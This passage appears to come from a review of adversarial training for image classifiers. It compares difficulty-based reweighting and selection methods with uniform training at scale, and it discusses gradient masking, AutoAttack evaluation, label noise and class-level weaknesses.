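Lee and colleagues link the amount of softening directly to difficulty. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), trains normally for 90 of 110 epochs and counts how often the network misclassifies each clean image. It rescales the counts to a score s between 0 for the easiest image and 1 for the hardest. For the remaining epochs, the training label for an image is

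true class: 1 − (1 − λ) · s

each other class: (1 − λ) · s / (C − 1)

where C is the number of classes and λ is the value that the true class gets for the hardest image. On CIFAR-10, with λ = 0.5, the easiest image keeps a label of 1. An image with s = 0.5 gets 0.75 for the true class and about 0.03 for each other class, and the hardest image gets 0.5 and about 0.06.

The table compares DPLS with removing the hardest tenth and with uniform smoothing, which softens every label equally. Lee and colleagues only approximately matched the average amount of smoothing. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 is a small dataset of larger colour photographs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under A³ at 8/255.

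| Dataset | Standard adversarial training | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2% / 51.8% | 86.4% / 52.6% | 87.0% / 52.0% | 87.1% / 54.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9% / 27.4% | 62.3% / 28.1% | 63.0% / 27.7% | 63.0% / 29.3% |
| SVHN | 93.0% / 35.2% | 92.7% / 40.9% | 92.7% / 38.4% | 92.9% / 42.0% |
| STL-10 | 67.0% / 33.1% | 66.8% / 33.2% | 66.9% / 32.1% | 66.2% / 34.8% |

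On CIFAR-10, uniform smoothing gained 0.2 points and DPLS gained 2.2 with nearly the same average smoothing, so it matters which labels are softened. DPLS also lost almost no clean accuracy there, unlike removal. Lowering the weight of hard images in proportion to the same difficulty score gave 53.2% robust and 86.1% clean accuracy, both lower than with DPLS. Hard images seem to be worth keeping at full weight as long as their labels are softened.

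The SVHN result needs some caution. DPLS raised robust accuracy from 52.9% to 76.5% under PGD, but only from 35.2% to 42.0% under A³. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such a large difference between the gains resembles gradient masking. They saw no such effect on the other datasets, and on CIFAR-10 DPLS also improved accuracy by one point under RayS, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, not its gradients.

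DPLS helps less when the starting method is stronger. On CIFAR-10, it added 2.2 points to standard adversarial training, 1.1 to TRADES and about 0.6 to AWP. It also raised MART from 52.2% to 53.2%. DPLS and MART are compatible because MART puts its extra weight on a term that does not use the label, while DPLS only reduces the pressure to match the label.

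## The case for treating all examples alike, and the test of stronger attacks

Difficulty-proportional label smoothing helped less as the starting method got stronger, as advocates of uniform training would expect. They think robustness depends mostly on how well researchers run the training and how much data and computation they use, and that a rule favouring or sparing certain images mainly makes up for a weak baseline.

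### Early stopping and careful settings

Rice, Wong and Kolter made this argument in 2020, in the paper that documented robust overfitting. They found that early stopping alone let standard adversarial training match nearly all the newer methods. In 2021, Pang, Yang and colleagues showed in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that a slightly different weight decay, the penalty that keeps a network's weights small, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. MART and GAIRAT each reported a gain of about 6 points under PGD, so a difference in settings could produce or hide an effect of that size.

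*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 results for standard adversarial training and MART, using held-out images to choose each method's best checkpoint. For standard adversarial training, the best checkpoint was 1.7 to 6.8 points more robust than the last one, depending on which of five attacks the test used. MART's best checkpoint was another 0.6 to 2.5 points more robust, but its clean accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 83.7% for standard adversarial training. Early stopping therefore helped more than MART's special treatment of misclassified images, and it did not lower clean accuracy.

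### More data and larger networks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, shows the progress of uniform training on CIFAR-10. Much of the recent progress comes from synthetic images produced by diffusion models, a type of image generator. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used up to 50 million of them. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used 300 million. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual Wide ResNet with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

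| Uniform training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, original model | WRN-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| With early stopping (2020) | WRN-34-20 | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| With tuned settings (2021) | WRN-34-20 | 86.4% | 54.4% |
| With 20 million synthetic images (2023) | WRN-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| With 50 million synthetic images (2023) | WRN-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
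| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

A smaller network trained with twenty million synthetic images scored about 13 points higher than the tuned model from 2021. By comparison, MAIL's weights added 0.5 points to TRADES. Synthetic data also raised clean accuracy, which reweighting usually lowers.

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by training a smaller transformer on different mixtures of original and synthetic images. It scored 56.9% under 40-step PGD with only the original photographs, 73.8% with 90% synthetic images, and 73.6% with synthetic images alone. A larger network and longer training also helped. The smaller transformer reached 71.3% under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs, while the larger one reached 75.0% after 10,000.

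The two teams with the highest results in the table did not select or reweight examples. Each used TRADES with ten attack steps, a fixed balance between clean and robust loss, and a fixed amount of label smoothing for every image.

The pattern is similar on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million larger photographs. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack from a network with a billion parameters and a dataset of a billion images. Its method saves computation by training lightly at first and intensively at the end, rather than by choosing among images. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.5% and credit synthetic data and larger models. The best ImageNet entry on RobustBench is at 62.1%, but that leaderboard is out of date. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found no model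 on it from later than 2024.

Among models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard trained without extra or synthetic images, the highest score is 58.1%, from *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024). This result favours selection, but the model is a WRN-34-20. With the narrower WRN-34-10, the same method scored 57.3%, lower than two methods that changed the perturbation bounds (58.0%) or the augmentation (57.8%) instead.

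### How far the argument from scale goes

The record results show that selection isn't necessary, although these teams did not test whether it would improve their models further. The results also weaken the case for shielding a network from hard examples. In the runs that Bartoldson and colleagues used to study scale, the network saw almost every synthetic image only once, so it had little chance to memorise any. Wu and colleagues trained their transformers without early stopping and used the last checkpoint. But more data doesn't always prevent overfitting. On ImageNet, Wu, Huang and colleagues still saw it after the training loss began to oscillate, and had to add measures against it.

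Scale also takes an enormous amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations for their best model. They fitted a formula to smaller runs to predict the loss from the number of parameters N and training images D:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and E is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. In the full formula, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Selective training mostly addresses the separate problem of getting useful robustness from little computation.

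The 90% limit may be partly due to the test. In a small study, people also classified about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some attacks had changed an image so much that its original label no longer fit. No weighting rule could correct a classifier's errors on those images.

Pan, Tang and colleagues also suggest, in *Rethinking RobustBench*, that the close similarity between synthetic images and test images may inflate scores. If this effect is large, part of the gain from synthetic data would not carry over to new photographs. The similarity could not explain the gains from early stopping, which came before synthetic data.

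### How an attack can miss a vulnerable image

Most of the reported gains from weighting and selection were measured with PGD. Gradient masking can make these gains look larger than they are, because PGD follows the gradient of the loss. If that gradient points the wrong way or disappears, the attack fails even though a successful perturbation exists.

For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient that PGD follows is

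∇ₓL = Σ over k of p_k · ∇z_k − ∇z_y

where z_k is the score (logit) for class k and p_k its probability. The attack pushes the true class down and pushes every class up in proportion to its probability. To change the prediction, only one rival has to overtake the true class. If all the scores are close together, all the probabilities are similar, so the attack spends much of its effort on classes that have no chance of winning.

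This can mislead PGD, as an example with three classes shows. Suppose the attacker controls one quantity t, between −1 and 1, and starts at t = 0. The true class always scores 0.3. The nearest rival scores 0.2 + 0.2t, so it wins if t goes above 0.5. A distant class scores −0.5 − 0.5t and can never win. At the start, the rival has a probability of 0.384 and the distant class 0.191. The loss gradient is 0.384 · 0.2 − 0.191 · 0.5, or about −0.02, so PGD lowers t, which is the wrong direction.

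Multiplying all the scores by 10 before computing the loss doesn't change the classifier's predictions, but it reduces the distant class's probability to 0.0002. The gradient becomes positive, so PGD raises t and finds the error.

| | True class | Nearest rival | Distant class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | Correct |
| Ordinary PGD, ending at t = −1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Correct |
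| PGD on scores multiplied by 10, ending at t = 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −1.0 | Wrong |

Very large score differences cause the opposite problem. If the true class leads by 15 points, multiplying the scores by 10 makes the lead 150. The other classes' probabilities are then too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. More steps fix neither problem, because each step uses the same misleading or missing gradient.

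### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to catch such failures without tuning an attack for each model. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one tries random changes to square patches without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four.

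One of the PGD versions replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form, this is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss doesn't change. In the example above, the DLR loss is −0.125 at the start with either set of scores, and its gradient points towards the error.

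For models trained uniformly, a good PGD attack usually comes close to AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues put the difference at about one point for a 40-step PGD attack with a margin-based loss. A much larger difference suggests that a model's robustness partly depends on the choice of attack.

### GAIRAT under a scaled attack

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, applied this test to GAIRAT, which gives images more weight the fewer PGD steps it takes to get them misclassified. They trained a WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10 with the method's published code, then attacked it with PGD after multiplying the scores by a constant. They tried constants from 0.01 to 100, and the attack was strongest at 10. PGD+ is a stronger version of PGD with 40 steps and five random starts. The figures in the two columns for ordinary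 attacks come from earlier papers, and those in the other two come from Hitaj and colleagues.

| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | PGD+ | PGD, scores × 10 | PGD+, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.7% | 46.1% | 52.6% | 50.0% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.8% | 45.8% | 68.6% | 69.3% |
| GAIRAT | 53.8% | 50.3% | 43.9% | 43.3% |

GAIRAT's accuracy fell by ten points under the scaled 20-step attack. Scaling made the attack weaker against the other two models, so their lowest scores came from ordinary PGD. Each model's lowest score is the best estimate of its robustness, which puts GAIRAT at 43.3% and standard training at 46.1%. GAIRAT therefore trails standard training by almost 3 points, although it led by 7 under ordinary PGD. A longer attack would not have revealed the problem, because even 200 small steps of ordinary PGD barely reduced GAIRAT's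 accuracy.

Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, but GAIRAT trails standard training by even more in the AutoAttack figures that Li and Spratling collected. Part of the reason is that the standard model in the table above comes from the end of training, after robust overfitting. This also made GAIRAT's original advantage look larger.

Unequal weights can produce this weakness. Cross-entropy normally keeps raising the true class's score even after the prediction is safe, but GAIRAT nearly stops this once an image withstands ten PGD steps. Training then does little to separate the scores, which fits the narrow margins that Kanai and colleagues found. When scores are this close, the gradient spreads over many classes, as in the three-class example.

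The rule may also encourage gradient masking. An image loses its weight when PGD fails, whether the boundary is far away or the gradient is misleading, so a misleading gradient reduces further training on the image just as a distant boundary does. Hitaj and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain why the weakness is so specific to the attack used in training.

### Replies to the criticism

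MAIL's continuous margin did not solve the problem by itself, which counts against the reply that GAIRAT's measure is at fault, rather than the idea of weighting. MAIL-AT, whose weights are also very steep, was almost 12 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD, while the drop for standard training was less than one point. Only the milder MAIL-TRADES kept a small lead over its unweighted counterpart.

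The results on RobustBench are more favourable to GAIRAT. A WRN-28-10 trained with GAIRAT on extra images has 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the method doesn't always produce a fragile model. But *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reached 59.5% with the same architecture and extra images, without weighting the examples. GAIRAT also used a slightly smaller perturbation budget. In this comparison, the weights did no visible harm to robustness but didn't improve it.

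Kanai and colleagues' alternative loss beat standard training under AutoAttack, so the re-evaluation is much weaker evidence against treating unstable images specially in general than against using steep weights.

### Label leaking and catastrophic overfitting

Masking can also arise when every image counts equally, if the attack used in training is too simple. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described one form, label leaking, in 2016. Networks trained with a one-step attack classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones, even though an attack is supposed to make images harder to classify.

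The reason is that FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation. For a linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the attacked image is

x′ = x − ε · y · sign(w)

Every image of one class gets the same faint pattern, and every image of the other class gets the pattern's negative. A deep network can learn to infer the label from the pattern instead of the object. That doesn't protect it against an attacker who uses a different pattern. To prevent this, Kurakin and colleagues computed the perturbation without the true label, for example by using the network's top prediction. Attacks with several steps and a random start also vary more, so their patterns are harder to recognise.

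Catastrophic overfitting is a more complete failure. During one-step training, a network suddenly loses almost all its accuracy against multi-step attacks but still withstands the one-step attack, because it has learned to make that single step fail. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four one-step methods on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

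| One-step method | Budget 2/255 | Budget 12/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.8% / 74.7% | 80.2% / 0.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 90.6% / 71.5% | 61.7% / 0.0% |
| N-FGSM, with stronger noise | 89.3% / 73.1% | 62.6% / 30.2% |
| lᵖ-FGSM, with an adaptive norm | 89.0% / 76.1% | 71.1% / 32.1% |

Plain FGSM works well at the small budget but fails completely at the large one. Its clean accuracy there is the highest of the four, so this failure can't be detected from clean accuracy. The paper attributes the failure to gradients concentrated on a few pixels. FGSM ignores the size of each gradient value and moves every pixel by the full budget, which gives too much weight to pixels that hardly matter. The lᵖ method adjusts the shape of the step according to how concentrated the gradient is.

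PGD can overstate a model's robustness even when training avoids collapse. At a budget of 8/255, the lᵖ method scored 51.3% under 50-step PGD but 42.4% under AutoAttack. Selective methods also need testing with AutoAttack, even if they train with several steps, because Losch and colleagues saw collapse with multi-step PGD.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of a selection rule gives the rule and uniform training the same computation, including the time spent scoring images, and the same tuning effort. Uniform training could stay within that budget by using fewer attack steps per image, as Hua and colleagues did with TRADES. Without these controls, the rule may only be beating a badly tuned baseline, as may have happened with AGAT on CIFAR-10. Two fast methods on RobustBench with the same architecture scored 43.2% and 43.9% under AutoAttack, well above AGAT's full-PGD baseline,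 which was measured with an easier test.

A fair comparison also requires both methods to use the same training images and augmentation. On RobustBench, MART reached 56.3% with a WRN-28-10 and extra images, while uniform training with extra images reached 59.5% on the same architecture. MART did beat the 53.4% for early stopping alone, but that result was obtained without extra images.

A fair comparison has to use early stopping for both methods, with held-out images to choose the checkpoints. In the results in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, MART's best checkpoint leads standard training's last checkpoint by 9.2 points under one of the attacks, but it leads standard training's best checkpoint by only 2.3 points.

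Comparing the selected examples with a random subset of the same size shows whether the ranking matters, and repeating the runs shows whether the difference is more than chance. Ye and colleagues reported a ten-point lead over random selection for their margin rule on CIFAR-10, but didn't say how much the results varied between runs. Asante and colleagues tested the same rule over three runs, attacking 20% of each batch. It did no better than random selection on CIFAR-10, better on CIFAR-100 and worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Their result doesn't settle the matter, because they were testing a competitor's method and their version was suspiciously slow. But the lead on CIFAR-10 is weak support for the rule when another group didn't reproduce it.

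Finally, the attack has to suit the defence. Tests of a reweighted model should at least try scaling the model's scores and using a loss that ignores their scale. Reporting accuracy separately for the kinds of images that training rarely attacked would also help, since a selective method is most likely to fail on them.

AutoAttack is a good minimum test, but it can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, raised the AutoAttack score of Bartoldson and colleagues' best model from 73.7% to 75.3%. Bunzel's ranking uses only AutoAttack scores, so it lists the modified model as the most robust on CIFAR-10. An attack that replaced the MeanSparse operation with a smoother approximation when computing gradients cut the modified model's accuracy to 73.1%, below that of the original model.

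## Which images turn out to be the most unstable

Stronger attacks can show whether a selection rule helps, but not what kinds of images it selects. A highly ranked image may be an ordinary photograph close to the decision boundary, a mislabeled one, a rare subtype of its class, or a member of a class that the network handles badly. Extra weight makes sense for ordinary images near the boundary. Wrong labels need correcting, rare subtypes need more examples, and for a class the network handles badly, the remedy may need to cover the whole class.

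### Whether the camps mean the same images

The researchers who favour hard images and those who avoid them seem to mean broadly the same images. Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, score each training image by its "robustness confidence", a running average of the probability that the network gives the true class under attack:

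c(t) = α · c(t − 1) + (1 − α) · p_y(x + δ)

Here t is the epoch, and α sets how slowly the average changes. The score correlated with measures from several other papers, including GAIRAT and the work on learning stability. Ge and colleagues then used the score to compare methods. On low-scoring images, MART and GAIRAT strengthen the training against attacks, while friendly adversarial training and TEAT, a method that discourages memorisation, weaken it.

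Dong and colleagues compared rankings of the images more directly, averaging each ranking over ten training runs on CIFAR-10. Images with low learning stability also tended to have a small flip distance and a low probability for the true class without an attack, and the model tended to take more epochs to first classify them correctly under attack. Dong and colleagues did not compare these rankings with a measure of change in the neighbourhood, such as AGAT's score.

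Two rankings can correlate well over the whole dataset and still disagree about which images are the most unstable. If two normally distributed scores had a correlation of 0.7, their top fifths would share only about 56% of their images. Dong and colleagues plot the correlations but don't count how many images are at the top of both rankings. Most selection methods also use scores from a single half-trained network, which should agree less well than averages over ten runs.

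### Wrong labels

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, inspected every training image that their adversarially trained networks got wrong. In both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found mislabelled images among these, and ordinary training had fitted the wrong labels.

They also ran a controlled test in which they gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, or about 9,000 images. An ordinary network fitted all the training labels. An adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels, so an error that remained at the end of training was almost certain to be noise. But the network still learned roughly 7,100 of the 8,100 wrong labels (about 900 of the random labels would be correct by chance). Looking for errors at the end of training would therefore have found only about an eighth of the wrong labels.

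A theorem in the same paper explains how wrong labels can make a classifier vulnerable. Suppose the images form k clusters of radius ρ, each containing a single class and at least a share c/k of the data, and that each label is wrong with probability η. With probability 1 − δ, every cluster contains a mislabelled training image if the number of training images m satisfies

m ≥ k / (η · c) · log(k / δ)

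With 100 equally likely clusters and 1% of labels wrong, about 76,000 training images are enough to ensure, with 95% probability, that any classifier fitting all the training labels makes a wrong prediction within 2ρ of every point in the clusters. An attacker who can change an image by up to 2ρ then always succeeds. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) extends the guarantee to all bounded data distributions and finds that random label errors are nearly as harmful to robustness as errors an attacker chooses.

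Two photographs from the same class usually differ by far more than 8/255 per colour value, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how much damage wrong labels do on CIFAR-10. Mislabelled images probably make up only a small part of any large selection. Dong and colleagues looked at the least stable images and found them ambiguous rather than simply mislabelled. If 1% of CIFAR-10's training labels were wrong, those 500 images could make up at most a twentieth of the hardest 10,000, though they could still be a large share of the very hardest images.

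### Rare subtypes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, studied images that look unlike the rest of their class. They identified them with a memorisation value from earlier work on ordinary training:

mem(x) = P(correct on x after training with x) − P(correct on x after training without x)

A high value means that the network doesn't learn to recognise the image just by training on the others. Xu and colleagues call an image atypical if its value is above 0.15, which covers more than 10% of CIFAR-10 and more than 40% of CIFAR-100. They also identify atypical test images, which a network tends to classify correctly only if it has trained on a particular atypical image.

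In standard adversarial training on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 eventually fitted nearly all the atypical training images when they were clean and about 80% of them under attack. On the atypical test images, clean accuracy gradually rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed near 10% throughout. This is probably because learning to withstand attacks takes more examples than learning to classify clean images, and a rare subtype may have only one or two.

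Adversarial training on atypical images also lowered accuracy on typical ones. Xu and colleagues trained with all, a fifth or none of the atypical images, then tested on typical images at the end of training. The ResNet-18 had 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy without any atypical images, and 85% and 44% with all of them. Ordinary training showed no such loss. Xu and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from atypical images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. A network that learns to call such an image a plate becomes worse at recognising apples.

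Early stopping seems to prevent much of this damage. In another experiment, with a shorter training schedule, the most robust checkpoint of standard adversarial training had 59.0% robust accuracy on typical images, even though its training set included all the atypical ones.

Benign adversarial training (BAT) reduces the weight of an image only if it is atypical and the network misclassifies it under attack. The weight is e^(−αq), where q is the highest probability the network gives to any wrong class. With α = 1, an atypical image that the network wrongly calls an apple with probability 0.8 gets a weight of 0.45. BAT also adds a loss that separates the network's internal representations of typical images from different classes. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The middle columns show clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD.

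| Method | Typical images | Atypical images | All images, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, best checkpoint | 90.6% / 59.0% | 29.5% / 7.7% | 23.6% |
| MART | 85.3% / 62.2% | 25.3% / 10.1% | 24.4% |
| GAIRAT | 90.6% / 60.7% | 31.6% / 8.2% | 23.8% |
| BAT, α = 1 | 92.3% / 58.8% | 36.3% / 8.7% | 24.3% |

No method made the atypical images robust. MART and GAIRAT give more weight to vulnerable images, but their small gains under PGD were mostly on typical images. BAT mainly raised clean accuracy. Rarity also doesn't fully explain instability, since standard training still failed on 41% of the typical images under attack.

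Finer labels may help with subtypes. Sanyal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100, without adversarial examples, then added up its scores within each of the dataset's broader categories. At every attack budget they tested, this network made fewer errors under attack than one trained directly on the broader categories.

### Images that serve accuracy and images that serve robustness

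Ge and colleagues sort images by what they contribute to training. They call the 30% with the lowest robustness confidence "accuracy-crucial" and the 30% with the highest "robustness-crucial". To test whether these labels fit, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. At epoch 50, they changed the weight of either the clean-accuracy term or the stability term for one group and kept the default settings for all other images.

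Raising the clean-accuracy weight on the accuracy-crucial images from 1 to 1.5 clearly improved clean accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the overfitting but also greatly reduced clean accuracy. The same changes had little effect on the robustness-crucial images, which the network had already learned well.

Lowering the stability weight, normally 6, on the accuracy-crucial images raised clean accuracy more and reduced robustness less than lowering it on the robustness-crucial images. Raising it worked best on the robustness-crucial images. Ge and colleagues therefore set each image's stability weight by its rank, from a minimum for the least robust image to a maximum for the most robust. With a range of 1 to 10, an image in the middle gets 5.5. MART and GAIRAT do the reverse, giving more weight to less robust images.

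One-step training can use the same idea by taking smaller attack steps on the harder images. On CIFAR-10, this raised GradAlign's accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.4% to 40.6% and slightly improved its clean accuracy. For FGSM with a random start, clean accuracy rose from 76.1% to 89.2%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 38.9% to 37.3%. The change also prevented catastrophic overfitting over 100 epochs.

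The results fit the finding that GAIRAT narrows the margins of easy images without widening those of hard ones. Easy images apparently need continued training to stay robust. But the low-scoring group probably contains several kinds of image. Ge and colleagues note that these images vary widely in appearance within a class, as rare subtypes would, and that people struggle to recognise some of them.

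### Weak classes and similar pairs

Robust accuracy also differs greatly between classes. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness*, report that standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave an average accuracy of 43.4% under 20-step PGD, but only 14.5% on the worst class, 51.2 points below the best. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so a shortage of examples can't explain the gap.

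Similarity between classes better explains which images are unstable. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (Hou, Han and Li, 2023) shows that even untargeted attacks tend towards particular classes. PGD pushes an image more strongly towards likely classes than unlikely ones. If the network gives a dog image a 0.30 probability of being a cat and 0.01 of being a truck, the push towards "cat" has 30 times the weight of the push towards "truck". Cats and dogs therefore become each other's usual targets, while a class unlike the others is harder to attack.

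Dong and colleagues found evidence that ambiguous images make such confusion worse. They took an adversarially trained network and continued training it with attacks aimed mainly at the class "airplane". Robust accuracy on airplanes fell markedly, while the other classes did about as well as under attacks aimed elsewhere. This drop nearly disappeared when they used only stably learned images. They attribute this to the fact that an attack can give an ambiguous image real features of an airplane, which the network then has to learn to associate with a different class.

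Similar classes can also make robustness look higher than it is. Dong and colleagues added unstable images to a set of 10,000 stable ones and measured the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack. Adding unstable airplanes and ships together widened the gap substantially, mostly for ships. Adding either class alone, or one of them with horses, had a much smaller effect.

Hou and colleagues' method, self-paced adversarial training (SPAT), puts more weight on similar classes. It multiplies the network's class scores by factors based on the angle θ between the image's internal representation and the weight vector of each class:

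true class y: 1 − cos θ_y + β

wrong class j: cos θ_j + β

With β = 0.2, a cat class with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a dog image has a factor of 0.8, and a truck class with a similarity of 0.1 has a factor of 0.3. Confusing the dog with a cat therefore affects the loss more than confusing it with a truck. SPAT also adds a term that penalises any change in the class probabilities under attack, and penalises larger changes more.

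The added stability term contributed more than the class factors. In tests on a ResNet-18, SPAT scored 59.6% under 20-step PGD, which fell to 58.7% without the class factors and 56.1% without the stability term. In the main comparison, SPAT scored 48.1% under AutoAttack, against 47.9% for MART, 46.9% for standard training and 35.9% for GAIRAT. The small gaps between the first three deserve little weight, especially as the standard network scored lower under 100-step PGD (45.7%) than under AutoAttack, which is normally the stronger test.

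Hou and colleagues report that a classifier labeled over 40% of attacked dog images as cats after ordinary training, compared with 30.6% after SPAT. Any adversarial training should reduce such errors, so a comparison with standard adversarial training would have been more informative. Their main results don't include accuracy on the worst class.

### Dropping easy images early in the attack

Lin and colleagues try to help weak classes by selecting individual images. Their method, hard adversarial example mining (HAM), starts a ten-step PGD attack on the whole batch and, after three steps, drops every image that the network still classifies correctly. The rest go through the remaining seven steps, and the network trains only on them. An image gets more weight if a single attack step changed its scores sharply.

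Dropped images contribute no loss to that update, clean or adversarial. If 40% of the batch remains, a training step takes about 3 + 8 · 0.4 = 6.2 passes per image instead of 11, or 44% fewer. Lin and colleagues measured 78 seconds per epoch instead of 142, or 45% less. They begin dropping images only after epoch 50, because starting earlier made training unstable.

The table shows robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, converted from their error rates. Each cell gives the average accuracy, then the accuracy on the worst class. CFA is a rival method that adjusts the training settings for each class, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

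| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.4% / 14.5% | 50.9% / 34.1% | 35.5% / 20.8% |
| CFA | 55.9% / 33.6% | 55.3% / 39.2% | 33.7% / 15.5% |
| HAM | 52.0% / 35.8% | 61.7% / 53.0% | 39.0% / 27.0% |

HAM has the highest worst-class accuracy on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, CFA is within about two points of HAM and has a better average, so the case for selecting images instead of adjusting whole classes is weak there. On CIFAR-100, HAM's worst class has only 1% robust accuracy, even though Lin and colleagues added some clean loss to compensate for the small number of images per class.

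Part of the gain probably comes from avoiding robust overfitting. The standard network's average is close to the 43.5% that Lin and colleagues report for the end of standard training. Dong and colleagues' early-stopped network, with the same architecture, scored 52.1% under ten-step PGD, about the same as HAM. A fair test of the 21-point gain on the worst class would also need an early-stopped baseline.

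It is also unclear why HAM works. Lin and colleagues argue that easy images interfere with learning from hard ones, and found that their gradients pointed in slightly opposing directions (an average cosine of −0.11). But dropping the 10%, 20% or 30% of attacked images with the highest confidence raised worst-class accuracy by only 3.0, 0.8 and 0.6 points, respectively. Dropping up to 40% at random raised it by at most 2 points. HAM's much larger gain must depend on something else, perhaps the larger number of images it drops or the weights it gives the rest.

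Lin and colleagues also point out that classes with more easy images are more robust. In the 2023 version of their paper, the network was more confident on the attacked image than on the original for 27.7% of airplanes but only 4.1% of cats. This doesn't establish a cause, since any class the network had learned well would have more such images.

The lack of AutoAttack results is a serious gap because HAM resembles GAIRAT, whose apparent gains disappeared under stronger attacks. HAM gives no weight to images that are still classified correctly after a short PGD attack, and GAIRAT gives them almost none.

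### What removing hard images does to weak classes

Lin and colleagues also tested the reverse of HAM, dropping the hard attacked images and keeping the easy ones. On CIFAR-10, this raised average robust accuracy from 43.4% to 47.1%, but worst-class robust accuracy only from 14.5% to 16.1%. Dropping hard images therefore helped the average more than the weakest class, whereas HAM helped both.

Permanently removing images is harsher because the network never sees them again. The hardest images in CIFAR-10 are concentrated in a few animal classes, so a single cutoff for the whole dataset removes the most images from classes where the network is already weak.

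Even apart from this drawback, removing unstable images improves average robustness only modestly. When Dong and colleagues removed the least stable 20% of CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.1% to 48.2% with standard adversarial training and from 48.2% to 49.4% with TRADES. Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 and 3.6 points, respectively. They don't break these figures down by class, but cats and other weak classes probably account for much of the drop. For a user who cares about the worst class, removal seems to do more harm than good.

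### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the top-ranked images in different ways. Researchers would use the same set of trained networks to rank the CIFAR-10 training images by flip distance, loss, neighbourhood change and learning stability, then count how many images the top 5,000 of each ranking share. Several people would then label these images and a random 5,000 from the same classes, without seeing the original labels.

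The researchers would then retrain with one change at a time:

| Change | Explanation it tests | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the wrong labels | Label errors | Robust accuracy rises about as much as it does after removing the images |
| Add new photographs of the same subtypes | Rare subtypes | Robust accuracy rises on similar test images |
| Remove the top tenth of each class instead of the whole dataset | Weak classes | The effect of removal mostly disappears |
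| Correct the labels, then give the images extra weight | Informative boundary cases | The network beats one that gives random images the same extra weight |

Every version would need AutoAttack results for each class, in addition to the usual controls for a fair comparison. The second change would also need a control that adds the same number of ordinary photographs, because more data helps by itself.

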